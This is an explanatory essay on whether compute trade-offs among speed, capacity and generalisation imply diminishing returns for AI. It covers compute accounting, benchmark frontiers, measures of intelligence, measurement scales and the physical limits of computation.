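# Speed, capacity and generalisation under fixed compute: do the trade-offs imply diminishing returns for machine intelligence?

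## What it means to trade speed, capacity and generalisation under fixed compute

Computers can carry out only a limited number of arithmetic steps per second, and each step uses energy and costs money, so developers of an AI system have to decide how to use those steps. They can make the system larger, so that it stores more knowledge. They can make it smaller and faster, or let it work longer on each question. Usually they also want it to handle tasks unlike those in its training data. If these aims draw on the same limited supply of computation, a gain on one may mean a loss on another, and it is easy to infer that machine intelligence brings diminishing returns. Most of the evidence on whether that inference is sound comes from large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

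### How a language model spends operations

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Its parameters are adjustable numbers, usually billions of them. During training, a program feeds the model huge amounts of text and gradually changes the parameters to improve the predictions. During inference, when the finished model is run, the parameters stay fixed. The model produces a token, the computer adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

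An operation here means one addition or one multiplication. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so running the model takes about two operations per parameter per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives this figure for the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and estimates that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online engineering guide *How To Scale Your Model*, shows where the other four come from. Training also has to calculate how a change in each parameter would affect the error and pass the error back through the model's earlier layers, and each of these steps takes as much arithmetic as the original prediction.

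The rule is approximate because it leaves out attention, the mechanism that compares each new token with the earlier ones. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. By the guide's figures, it takes as much compute as the rest of the model once the number of tokens in the text reaches eight times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). For a width of 8,000, that is about 64,000 tokens.

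Mixture-of-experts models need a different adjustment. They send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks of parameters, so only those few perform operations, but the hardware must hold every block in memory. The research group Epoch AI suggests that an "8-way sparse" model of this kind costs about as much to run on short texts as a dense model half its size.

### The axes and the frontier

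Speed can mean serial speed or throughput, and one can change without the other. Serial speed is how quickly a model produces one chain of output, measured in tokens per second for one user. Throughput is the total output per second across all users or copies. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) applies a corresponding pair of terms from computer science to language models. Work is the total number of operations, and depth is the length of the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. Extra processors can share the work, but the depth sets a minimum running time.

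Capacity is how much a system can store and keep available. It includes the parameters, with the knowledge they carry, and working memory, which holds a running model's intermediate results for every token of the current text. According to the guide, these results take up 8 gigabytes for a moderately sized model processing a single text of 8,000 tokens.

Generalisation is performance on tasks that differ from those in training. It is the hardest of the three to measure, because someone has to decide which tasks count as different.

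Under a fixed compute budget, each possible design can be plotted as a point according to its speed, capacity and generalisation. These points form the attainable set. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The designs that no other design dominates form the Pareto frontier, the outer edge of the attainable set. Moving along the frontier means giving up some of one measure to gain more of another, at a rate that can vary along the frontier. Researchers can measure only the designs that somebody has built, so they have to estimate where the frontier lies. *Learning Pareto manifolds in high dimensions* (2025) draws the true frontier and the estimated one as separate lines.

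A real example is the trade-off between accuracy and answer length. Du, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured both in *OckBench* on 200 questions in mathematics, coding and science, and later extended the comparison to models from the first half of 2026. The labels in brackets are effort settings.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | 82.0 | 3,177 |
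| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 86.0 | 4,692 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 90.0 | 13,271 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.5 | 28,582 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (max) | 82.5 | 83,585 |

GPT-5.5 at medium effort dominates the last two rows because it is more accurate and uses far fewer tokens. None of the first three rows dominates another. Moving from the first to the second takes about 380 extra tokens per percentage point of accuracy, and moving from the second to the third takes about 2,100, so the return on extra tokens diminishes. The pattern might be different for operations, which nobody outside the companies can count because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of these models.

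### One budget, two models

Suppose the budget is 10¹⁵ operations per answer. A dense model with 10¹¹ parameters uses 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so it can write about 5,000 tokens. A model with 10¹⁰ parameters can write about 50,000 tokens if we ignore attention. With attention included, the guide's formula gives roughly 33,000 tokens for a single unbroken text, assuming a width of about 4,000. Which model answers better?

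Whether a smaller model can match a larger one by reasoning for longer depends on the question. If the larger model learned in training what year two countries signed a minor treaty and the smaller one did not, another 45,000 tokens of reasoning will not give the smaller model the answer.

If the question is a puzzle whose solution is hard to find but easy to check, the smaller model can make ten separate attempts of 5,000 tokens each. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The larger model gets only one attempt, so it does better only if its chance of success is above 65%. Without a way to check answers, the smaller model's chance falls back to about 10%, because nothing picks out the right answer from the ten. Assuming independence also favours the smaller model, because a model that has made a mistake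 once will often make it again.

The literature broadly supports this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that well-allocated computation at run time can help smaller models outperform larger ones on difficult reasoning tasks, with gains that depend on the task and the method of search or checking. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) predicts that the smaller model will do best on hard problems with verifiable answers, and the better base model on open-ended ones. However, it adds that a larger model may also make better use of extra attempts, because its candidates are better and more varied.

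Even on checkable questions, however, a small model can use more compute than a large one and do much worse. Du and colleagues' benchmark consists of such questions and includes a pair of models close to the 10¹⁵ example. Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion parameters, got 21.5% right using an average of 116,200 tokens per answer. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters out of 397 billion, got 67.5% right with 26,200 tokens. By the two-operations rule, the small model used about 2.1 × 10¹⁵ operations per answer and the large one about 0.9 × 10¹⁵. The small model made only one long attempt per question, which is a poor way to exploit a checker, and the benchmark deliberately picks questions on which models differ widely in answer length. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more tokens can make up for fewer parameters. *Rethinking Model Efficiency*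 (2026) found a similar pattern at smaller sizes. Larger models with short outputs did better than smaller ones with long reasoning, partly because the smaller ones often failed to give a final answer in the required format after a long chain.

A designer also cannot simply decide how many tokens a model will use. In one set of experiments in *Kinetics* (2025), which studies how best to split a fixed resource budget between longer answers and larger models, answers averaged only 14,000–16,000 tokens, although the limit was 32,768.

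Two models can use the same number of operations but take different amounts of time. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* estimates that the speed at which a company can serve a dense model is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its parameter count. The smaller model in the example would then produce tokens about 3.2 times as fast. It would take about 3.2 times as long to generate one chain of 50,000 tokens as the larger model would take to generate 5,000. If it instead made ten attempts in parallel, each of 5,000 tokens, it would finish in about a third of the larger model's time. The better choice therefore also depends on whether the task can be split into parts that run in parallel.

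### The argument

The case for diminishing returns from trade-offs runs like this:

1. A fixed compute budget bounds what any design can attain.
2. Speed, capacity and generalisation compete for that budget.
3. Each further gain on one of them costs more of the others than the last gain did.
4. So performance has a maximum.
5. So machine intelligence brings diminishing returns.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute, since a finite number of operations can only do so much, but it leaves the distance to the bound unknown. Premise 2 is an empirical claim. If one design were best at everything, the frontier would be a single point and there would be nothing to trade. The premise also need not hold for every pair of axes. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on kinds of text that differed from the training text. The loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) was higher by a roughly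 constant amount, but it improved in step with the loss on the training distribution. Over that range, the models that predicted familiar text better also predicted unfamiliar text better, which is some reason to doubt that capacity and generalisation always compete.

Premise 3 is about the shape of the frontier, so testing it requires measurements at several points along it. Step 4 gives a maximum for one stated budget, which is a weaker claim than the thesis that intelligence itself has an upper limit. The first problem is in Step 5, where "diminishing returns" can mean at least three different things.

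### Three senses of diminishing returns

**Diminishing returns along one frontier** mean that, under a fixed budget, each extra unit of one measure requires giving up more of another than the last. In the OckBench figures, for example, the tokens needed per point of accuracy rise from 380 to 2,100. This is the only sense of diminishing returns that premise 3 directly describes.

One way to measure returns is by how much performance improves as the compute budget grows. Kaplan and colleagues found that, when model size and data are well chosen, loss is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.050. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) uses a version of this curve with a floor that no amount of compute can get below, so the compute required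 climbs steeply as the loss approaches the floor.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue from curves like these that returns to raw compute shrink so much that developers with small budgets will eventually have models nearly as good as the best. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that each further tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Such small gains are weak evidence that ability itself is levelling off, because the paper's fitted curve flattens near 95%, and any percentage score must flatten as it nears 100%, whether or not the underlying ability is still improving.

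Progress per year need not slow even when returns to each unit of compute diminish severely, provided the supply of effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) grows fast enough. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that this supply grows about tenfold a year from better chips, more investment and better algorithms together. At that rate, loss would fall by the same 11% every year if Kaplan and colleagues' curve held throughout. According to *The Race to Efficiency* (2025), cutting the loss by about a third could take 3,000 times the hardware or training time without efficiency gains, but takes well under a decade if efficiency improves fast enough.

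Progress can speed up even as each improvement gets harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI systems that do AI research on a fixed stock of hardware, where each advance takes more research effort than the last. Progress still accelerates in the model if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles two quantities. The first is the research labour that a given amount of compute supplies. The second is the most research that could be done with unlimited automated labour, limited only by the tasks that still need humans.

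### Why the answer matters

Genewein and colleagues think that AI is unlikely to plateau near human intelligence and that diminishing returns or hard limits in scaling effective compute may determine how far it gets. They expect slow progress if steady gains in capability need exponentially more effective compute. If capability instead grows in proportion to effective compute, it will grow exponentially as long as current trends continue.

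Whether returns diminish matters most when hardware is fixed but software can still improve. The research organisation Forethought argues that AI systems able to automate AI development could produce dramatically more advanced systems within months, without any more computing power. Tadepalli's simulations produce this kind of self-sustaining acceleration 49% of the time. His central estimate for the efficiency condition is 1.07, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52, and any value above 1 is enough to sustain the acceleration. A modest error in measuring returns could therefore change the forecast from runaway progress to gradual slowdown, or the reverse.

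Whether returns diminish also depends on which output is measured. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses, with heavy caveats, that once AI matches top human experts, each tenfold increase in effective compute could allow three times as many copies, make them 1.25 times as fast and raise their quality by about 1.2 standard deviations on the scale of human professionals. Six such increases would mean roughly a thousand times as many copies, each running about four times as fast. Even if quality improved much less than that, the added copies and speed could let the system do vastly more work.

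## Choosing the budget, the axes and the scale of measurement

To plot a frontier, an assessor has to choose which resource to hold fixed, what each axis measures and what scale to use. Any of these choices can make a trade-off appear where none exists, hide a real one, or change its shape.

### Which budget to hold fixed

"Fixed compute" can mean at least six things.

| Budget | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
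|---|---|---|
| Chips | What can this hardware run? | How long an answer takes |
| Operations per answer | How much arithmetic does an answer need? | Training, and time spent moving data |
| Lifetime operations | How much arithmetic do training and all later use need together? | How quickly answers arrive |
| Joules | How far does a power supply go? | The cost of the chips |
| Dollars | What can a buyer afford? | Why the price is what it is |
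| Seconds | How long does a user wait? | How many chips are working at once |

The ranking of two systems can reverse when the budget changes. When the budget is operations per answer, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B dominates Qwen3.5-9B on the OckBench questions. When the budget is one chip with 100 gigabytes of memory, only the smaller model fits, because at two bytes per parameter it needs 18 gigabytes and the larger one needs about 794.

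A budget of lifetime operations includes training as well as running the model. Suppose two dense models answer equally well, one with 100 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens and the other with 20 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, training took 6 × 10²³ operations for the large model and 1.2 × 10²⁴ for the small one. Running the small model takes 1.6 × 10¹¹ fewer operations per token, so it makes up for its extra training after about 3.75 trillion tokens. A developer who expects to serve fewer tokens than that should prefer the large model.

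*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compared three versions of the transformer on the same hardware and found that their ranking reversed when the measure of efficiency changed. The Universal Transformer reuses the same parameters in every layer, so it does well for its parameter count but poorly for the number of operations it performs. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, does poorly for its parameter count but well for its operations and speed. Counting only parameters would have ruled out this design, which later became standard.

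Operation counts also miss the time a chip spends fetching data from memory. *Kinetics* measured the Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. Counting operations alone, every size held a meaningful part of the frontier. The paper then converted memory traffic into an equivalent number of operations and added it to the total. Now the 14-billion model beat the 4- and 8-billion models even at low accuracy, and the 0.6-billion model stayed on the frontier only where accuracy was negligible. Small models lose out because their working memory is large for their size. The 0.6-billion model occupies 1.2 gigabytes but needs another 3.5 to hold its intermediate results for 32,000 tokens. The 32-billion model, about 50 times as large, needs only 8. (The calculation assumes that many users share each reading of the parameters, so it suits a busy data centre better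 than a laptop.)

A budget in seconds can cover one user's wait, a batch of requests or a training run, and it can change which design is best. *Time Matters* (2024) concludes that developers with a fixed training time should build models with fewer, wider layers than is common, because these run faster and can train on more data in that time.

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts energy use at 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per output token, depending on model size. A model that writes ten times as many tokens as another can therefore use half the energy, since an answer of 50,000 tokens takes 5 watt-hours at the bottom of that range and an answer of 5,000 tokens takes 10 watt-hours at the top.

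### Why a price is a poor measure of compute

Outsiders can often see only the dollar cost of using a model, and developers commonly compare models by their listed price per million tokens. These prices can rank models incorrectly even by dollar cost. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks. In 55 of 252 comparisons, or 21.8%, the model with the lower listed price produced the larger bill. In a revised version of the paper, with twelve sets of tasks, the share is 32%.

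Most of the reversals come from thinking tokens, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash cost $3 per million output tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $14. But Gemini used 208.7 million thinking tokens on the nine sets, costing $626, while GPT-5.2 used 34.1 million, costing $477. When Chen and colleagues set the cost of thinking tokens to zero, 70% of the reversals disappeared.

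A model that costs more to run may also give better answers, so a larger bill does not show that it is dominated. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) points out that Chen and colleagues analysed cost separately from quality and ran each model at a single reasoning setting. Many models now have several settings, often at the same listed price. According to *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), all the effort levels of GPT-5.6 cost the same per token, so a graph of ability against token price would show them at the same price, however many tokens each one uses.

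The amount of text in a token also varies between models. *Switchcraft* (2026) found that Qwen-3.5-9B splits the same text into about twice as many input tokens as the GPT models do. At the same price per million input tokens, a dollar therefore buys about half as much text with Qwen.

Using the final bill instead of the listed price fixes these problems, but the bill still doesn't directly measure operations, because it also depends on competition and the seller's margin. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the price of reasoning models fell from 83 times that of other models to 0.51 times within two quarters, and attributes the fall to the arrival of DeepSeek-R1, an open competitor. Some of that fall may reflect a model that was cheaper to run, but a seller can also cut its price without reducing the number of operations.

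Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. After they restricted the data to open models to control for competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, a factor of about three a year remained, which they attributed to better algorithms. Attributing a tenfold yearly fall in price entirely to algorithms would give a thousandfold gain over three years, instead of about 27-fold.

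Costs can also depend on how a provider runs its servers. An AI agent that works in many steps can keep its earlier reasoning in the text or drop it. *Think or Remember* (2026) compared the two from 103 matched starting points. Dropping the reasoning cost more if the server could reuse its stored calculations for text the model had generated, because the server then had to redo those calculations for everything after the gap. If the server reused nothing, dropping the reasoning cost less. The responses and success rates were identical in both cost comparisons.

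### What counts as generalisation

An assessor measuring generalisation has to decide which tasks count as new and whether to credit a system for what it already knew. Two well-known formal definitions of machine intelligence treat prior knowledge in opposite ways.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is any computable task, in the form of a program that sends the agent observations and rewards, with a total reward of at most 1. The score of an agent π is a weighted sum over all such environments μ:

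Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple tasks count most. Perfect play in a game that takes 30 bits to describe adds 2⁻³⁰ to the score. An agent gains about ten times as much by earning 0.01 more reward in a 20-bit environment. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would therefore score very low.

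Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no program can compute K for every task, but *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops a practical approximation. The ranking of agents can also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. The weights rest on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this principle as a basis for defining intelligence. If the tasks people care about take long programs to describe, they also have almost no influence on the score.

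Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Each task contributes roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the score is a weighted average over a chosen range of tasks. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it gets from training. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the simplest program that did best in training also passes the test, and it rises with the amount of rewriting that program needs. If the passing program is 1,000 bits long and the training program leaves 300 of them to be found, the difficulty is 0.3.

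Suppose two systems both start with priors of 0.2 and reach the same skill on the same task, one after experience of 0.3 and the other after 0.8. On Chollet's formula, the faster learner scores twice as high. On Legg and Hutter's measure, its only advantage is the extra reward it collects while the other is still learning, which may be very little.

This matters for premise 2 of the argument for diminishing returns, which says that capacity and generalisation compete. Legg and Hutter give full credit for an ability however the system came by it. A model that stores more useful knowledge will usually score higher, so capacity and generalisation rise together. Chollet puts the same knowledge in the denominator. If a model reaches the same skill with more relevant knowledge built in, its score falls, and the graph shows a trade-off although the model does no task worse than before. (Irrelevant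 knowledge costs almost nothing on this formula, so it does not penalise size as such.)

Compute can cause the same trouble. Legg and Hutter leave it out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Chollet suggests that others might add efficiency in computation, time or energy to his formula. An assessor who does this should not then plot the result against compute, because the division alone can produce a decline. If doubling the compute from one unit to two raises a score from 10 to 15, ability per unit of compute falls from 10 to 7.5 even though ability has risen.

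*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. For studying trade-offs, it seems safer to leave that question open and put ability, training data and compute on separate axes. This fits well with Chollet's own rule for fair comparison, which is to choose a level of skill that both systems can reach and compare how much experience each needs to reach it.

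Smith (2006), in *Mathematical definition of "intelligence" (and consequences)*, gives a general definition of intelligence and constructs an algorithm that is, in the long run, as intelligent as any other in every dimension at once. Such an algorithm would remove trade-offs between abilities, but its obvious versions waste so much computation that Smith calls them useless in practice. The result is therefore little help to anyone with a fixed compute budget.

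### How the scale changes the apparent pace of progress

People who agree on which of two systems is better can still disagree about how much better it is. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, thinks researchers have paid too little attention to this problem, and uses chess to explain it.

Chess ratings come from a model that gives each player a strength. The odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths, so a player of strength 10 has ten-to-one odds of beating a player of strength 1. The Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength, plus a constant. A lead of 400 Elo points therefore means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one.

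Take an imaginary program that gains 50 Elo points a year and plays against a fixed opponent that was its equal at the start. Ignoring draws, its record looks like this:

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The same progress in chess can be linear when measured in Elo, exponential when measured in the odds of winning, and steeply diminishing when measured in the chance of winning. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, and Ord notes that some papers contrast this with faster progress elsewhere, although the progress in chess could equally be called exponential. Overall measures of AI progress have the same problem, and there is often little agreement on which scale is the natural one.

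### What survives a change of scale

If an assessor replaces every score y on one axis with g(y), where g is any strictly increasing function, the designs keep the same order on that axis, including any ties. Dominance depends only on how the designs are ordered on each axis, so the same designs remain undominated and make up the frontier.

Rescaling y with an increasing function g can change which way the frontier bends. If the frontier was y = f(x), it is now g(f(x)). Its slope is g′(f) × f′, which has the same sign as before because g′ is positive, so the trade-off remains. But the direction of the bend depends on the second derivative, g″(f) × (f′)² + g′(f) × f″, and the first term can have the opposite sign from the second and outweigh it.

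For example, suppose three versions of a chess program lie on the frontier, playing 1, 2 and 3 moves per second with Elo ratings of 2,800, 2,600 and 2,300. The second move per second lowers the rating by 200 points and the third by 300, which fits premise 3, that each further gain in speed lowers performance more than the one before. If we convert the ratings to strengths, with the weakest version as 1, the strengths are about 17.8, 5.6 and 1. The second move per second then lowers strength by 12.2 and the third by only 4.6, so on this scale premise 3 is false of the same three programs.

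An assessor can turn any smoothly falling frontier between two measures, such as speed and ability, into a straight line by labelling each level of ability with the negative of the speed at which the frontier reaches it. Premise 3 is therefore neither true nor false until someone fixes the scale. The best reason to choose a scale is that equal steps on it are worth the same to the decision-maker, as may be true of revenue or completed jobs.

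If no scale has that claim, it helps to try several. In the OckBench results, GPT-5.5's rise from 86% to 90% took 5.7 times as many extra tokens as the step from GPT-5.4's 82% to 86%. Measured by the average number of questions per error, the later step is 1.8 times as large as the earlier one, so each unit of improvement still took about three times as many extra tokens. Returns would stop diminishing only on a scale that made the later step at least 5.7 times as large as the earlier one. The finding is therefore fairly robust to the choice of scale, although each step covers only eight of the 200 questions.

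Averages across tasks are less robust. Suppose system A gets 99.9% on one test and 50% on another, and system B gets 95% and 60%. B has the higher average percentage. If the score is instead the number of questions per error, A averages 501 and B about 11. Each system is better on one test, so which has the higher average depends on the scale. Legg and Hutter's sum and Chollet's average both require deciding beforehand how much a gain on one task is worth compared with a gain on another.

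Some quantities do not depend on the scale of measurement because it cancels out. Tadepalli notes that the level of AI technology in his model has no natural units. Squaring it would halve both the exponent that links technology to efficiency and the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find. His condition for accelerating progress uses the ratio of these exponents, which would stay the same.

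### When the ceiling is in the scale

Changing the scale can also add or remove a ceiling. Ord compares two measures of reliability, the percentage of tasks a system gets right and the mean time between failures, which is a standard measure in engineering. If each task takes an hour, a system that is right 90% of the time fails every 10 hours on average, one at 99% fails every 100 hours, and one at 99.9% every 1,000. The mean time between failures grows without limit as the percentage approaches 100%, where it is infinite.

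Both measures rank systems in the same order, but on a graph the percentage flattens as it nears 100%, while the time between failures can rise without limit. Neither curve is much evidence about intelligence in general. A system that reaches 100% has solved that kind of task but may still lack other abilities. Ord thinks the same caution applies to METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time.

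Other changes of scale make less difference. If a measure grows without limit, so does its logarithm, and if one reaches infinity by a certain date, the other does too. Ord calls two measures "similar" if unlimited growth in either implies unlimited growth in the other. Researchers who use similar measures can disagree about whether progress is exponential and still agree about whether it is heading for infinity in a finite time.

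### A checklist for reading a published frontier

1. Find the budget and its unit. If it is parameters or operations, look for measured times on named hardware as well.
2. Check that the cost covers a finished answer, including hidden reasoning and failed attempts, and not just one token.
3. If the cost is in dollars, look for the date and any discounts, and do not convert it into operations.
4. See whether each model appears at several effort settings. A single point per model can hide much of the frontier.
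5. Check that the developers tuned every design for the same budget. Dehghani and colleagues warn that a method which does almost as well with far less training proves little if nobody tried to shorten its rival's training. The method that reaches one score first may also be slower to reach a slightly higher one.
6. Look at how the ability score treats prior knowledge, training data and compute. If it divides by one of them, that quantity should not be on another axis.
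7. Note which designs are dominated, then redraw the curve on a logarithmic or odds scale. If it bends the other way, its shape is not evidence of diminishing returns.

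## Calculating the physical limits on computation

Physics limits how much computation is possible with a fixed amount of energy, mass, space or time. The most fundamental limits are so far beyond present hardware that they have little bearing on AI over the next few decades. It is more useful to know where physics forces a trade-off between speed and memory, and how much further conventional silicon chips can improve.

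### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information gives off a minimum amount of heat:

Q ≥ k_B T ln 2

Here T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature (300 kelvin), the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Lloyd's reasoning in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* starts from the fact that the basic laws of motion are one-to-one, so two different states of an isolated system never turn into the same state. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1, which turns two states of the memory into one. The difference between them must be preserved elsewhere, usually in the random motion of molecules, as heat.

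John von Neumann had speculated that every logical operation dissipates at least this much energy, but Landauer's result applies only to operations that lose information. NOT loses none, because the output determines the input. AND loses information, because three different pairs of inputs give an output of 0.

Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025) explain in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* that Landauer's principle also resolves an old puzzle about the second law of thermodynamics. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon that sorts fast gas molecules from slow ones without doing work, creating a temperature difference that could drive an engine. Charles Bennett showed in 1982 that the demon can, in principle, gather and store information about the molecules without giving off heat. But its memory eventually fills up, and clearing it takes at least as much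 energy as the engine gained. If erasure took no energy, the demon would break the second law. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, cites a 2012 experiment that confirmed the principle.

Cooling a computer does not reduce the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. At 4 kelvin, the minimum for the chip itself is 75 times lower than at room temperature (300 kelvin). But a refrigerator has to move the chip's heat into the room, and even a perfect one releases 75 times as much heat into the room as it takes from the chip. The total is therefore still at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

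### How fast a given amount of energy can compute

Quantum mechanics limits speed. To flip a bit, a physical system has to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed that this takes a time of at least

Δt = πħ / 2E

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. A system with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule.

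The quantum speed limit requires a system to have energy but, unlike Landauer's limit, does not require it to dissipate any. A bit that flips in a nanosecond needs only 1.7 × 10⁻²⁵ joules, about 17,000 times less than the heat from erasing it at room temperature. So for ordinary electronics, heat is a much tighter constraint than the quantum speed limit.

Hans Bremermann had made a rougher calculation in 1962. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) gives the result as 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second per kilogram, if all the mass counts as energy. The Margolus–Levitin formula gives four times as much. Lloyd notes that critics faulted Bremermann for misinterpreting the uncertainty relation between energy and time, so the Margolus–Levitin formula is safer to use.

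Splitting the energy among more logic gates does not change the total throughput in operations per second. With N gates, each gets 1/N of the energy and runs 1/N as fast as a single gate using all of it. A designer can therefore trade serial speed for parallelism by using many slow gates instead of a few fast ones.

### How much a given amount of matter can store

Jacob Bekenstein's bound limits the information in a sphere of radius R that contains energy E:

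I ≤ 2πER / (ħc ln 2) bits

where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, with its mass counted as energy, the bound comes to about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

Lloyd reaches a much lower figure, 2.1 × 10³¹ bits, by calculating how many distinct states the kilogram could take. In the arrangement he considers that stores the most information, all the matter has become light at 590 million kelvin. He leaves out some kinds of particle, but this hardly matters, because even 10,000 times as many kinds would raise the total only tenfold.

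Combining the speed and memory limits gives what Lloyd calls the "ultimate laptop". The table compares it with an ordinary laptop from around 2000 and two other one-kilogram machines he describes.

| One-kilogram computer | Operations per second | Bits | Operations per bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laptop, about 2000 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 1 |
| One bit on each atomic nucleus | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
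| One litre of light at the limit | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 2.1 × 10³¹ | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Compressed to a black hole | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10³⁴ |

Nobody knows how to build either of the last two, and Lloyd says the black-hole version may be impossible even in principle. Heat is a serious problem for the litre of light. To remove its errors as fast as possible, it would need 4 × 10²⁶ watts of power, slightly more than the output of the Sun. Even then it could tolerate less than one error in 10¹⁰ operations.

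Lloyd calculates that computers would take about 250 years to close the gap of 40 orders of magnitude at the pace of Moore's law, and he thinks it highly unlikely that the law will last that long. Markov considers bounds of this kind too loose to obstruct practical computers, which seems right. The bounds do prove that a finite budget allows only a finite amount of computation, which is the first premise of the argument for diminishing returns, but the maximum is so high that it has almost no practical consequences.

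### Why a larger memory is slower

Light takes 667 nanoseconds to cross a 100-metre hall and return. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second could do about 670 million while waiting for a reply from the far side. Suppose a model runs on chips spread across the hall and needs 100 successive round trips across it to produce each token. Those trips alone take at least 67 microseconds, so the serial speed cannot exceed 15,000 tokens per second, however many chips there are. Current models run slower than this mainly for other reasons, such as memory bandwidth. Throughput can still grow, because the chips can work on other users' requests while they wait.

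The same limit applies inside a single machine. At a fixed storage density, a memory with 1,000 times as many bits must be ten times as wide, or about 32 times as wide if it is flat. The longest time needed to retrieve a bit grows in proportion to the width.

A larger memory also takes longer to read in full. Markov points out that a chip's connections to the outside are limited by its perimeter or surface, while its storage grows with its area or volume. If a flat chip doubles in both length and width, it has four times the storage but only twice the edge, so reading everything takes twice as long. In an extreme case, reading 10²³ bits through a single connection at 10¹² bits per second would take more than 3,000 years.

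Moving data over a distance also takes energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists typical figures for modern chips. A 16-bit arithmetic operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, while fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as roughly 500 operations.

Lloyd's one-kilogram computer shows the trade-off between speed and memory. Its total speed depends only on its energy, so the number of bits multiplied by the speed of each bit is always 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Compressing the machine speeds up serial work but reduces its memory, which is proportional to the fourth root of volume by Lloyd's formula for light in a box. Shrinking the computer from a litre to a cubic centimetre cuts the memory by a factor of 5.6, makes each remaining bit flip 5.6 times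 as fast, and lets signals cross in a tenth of the time.

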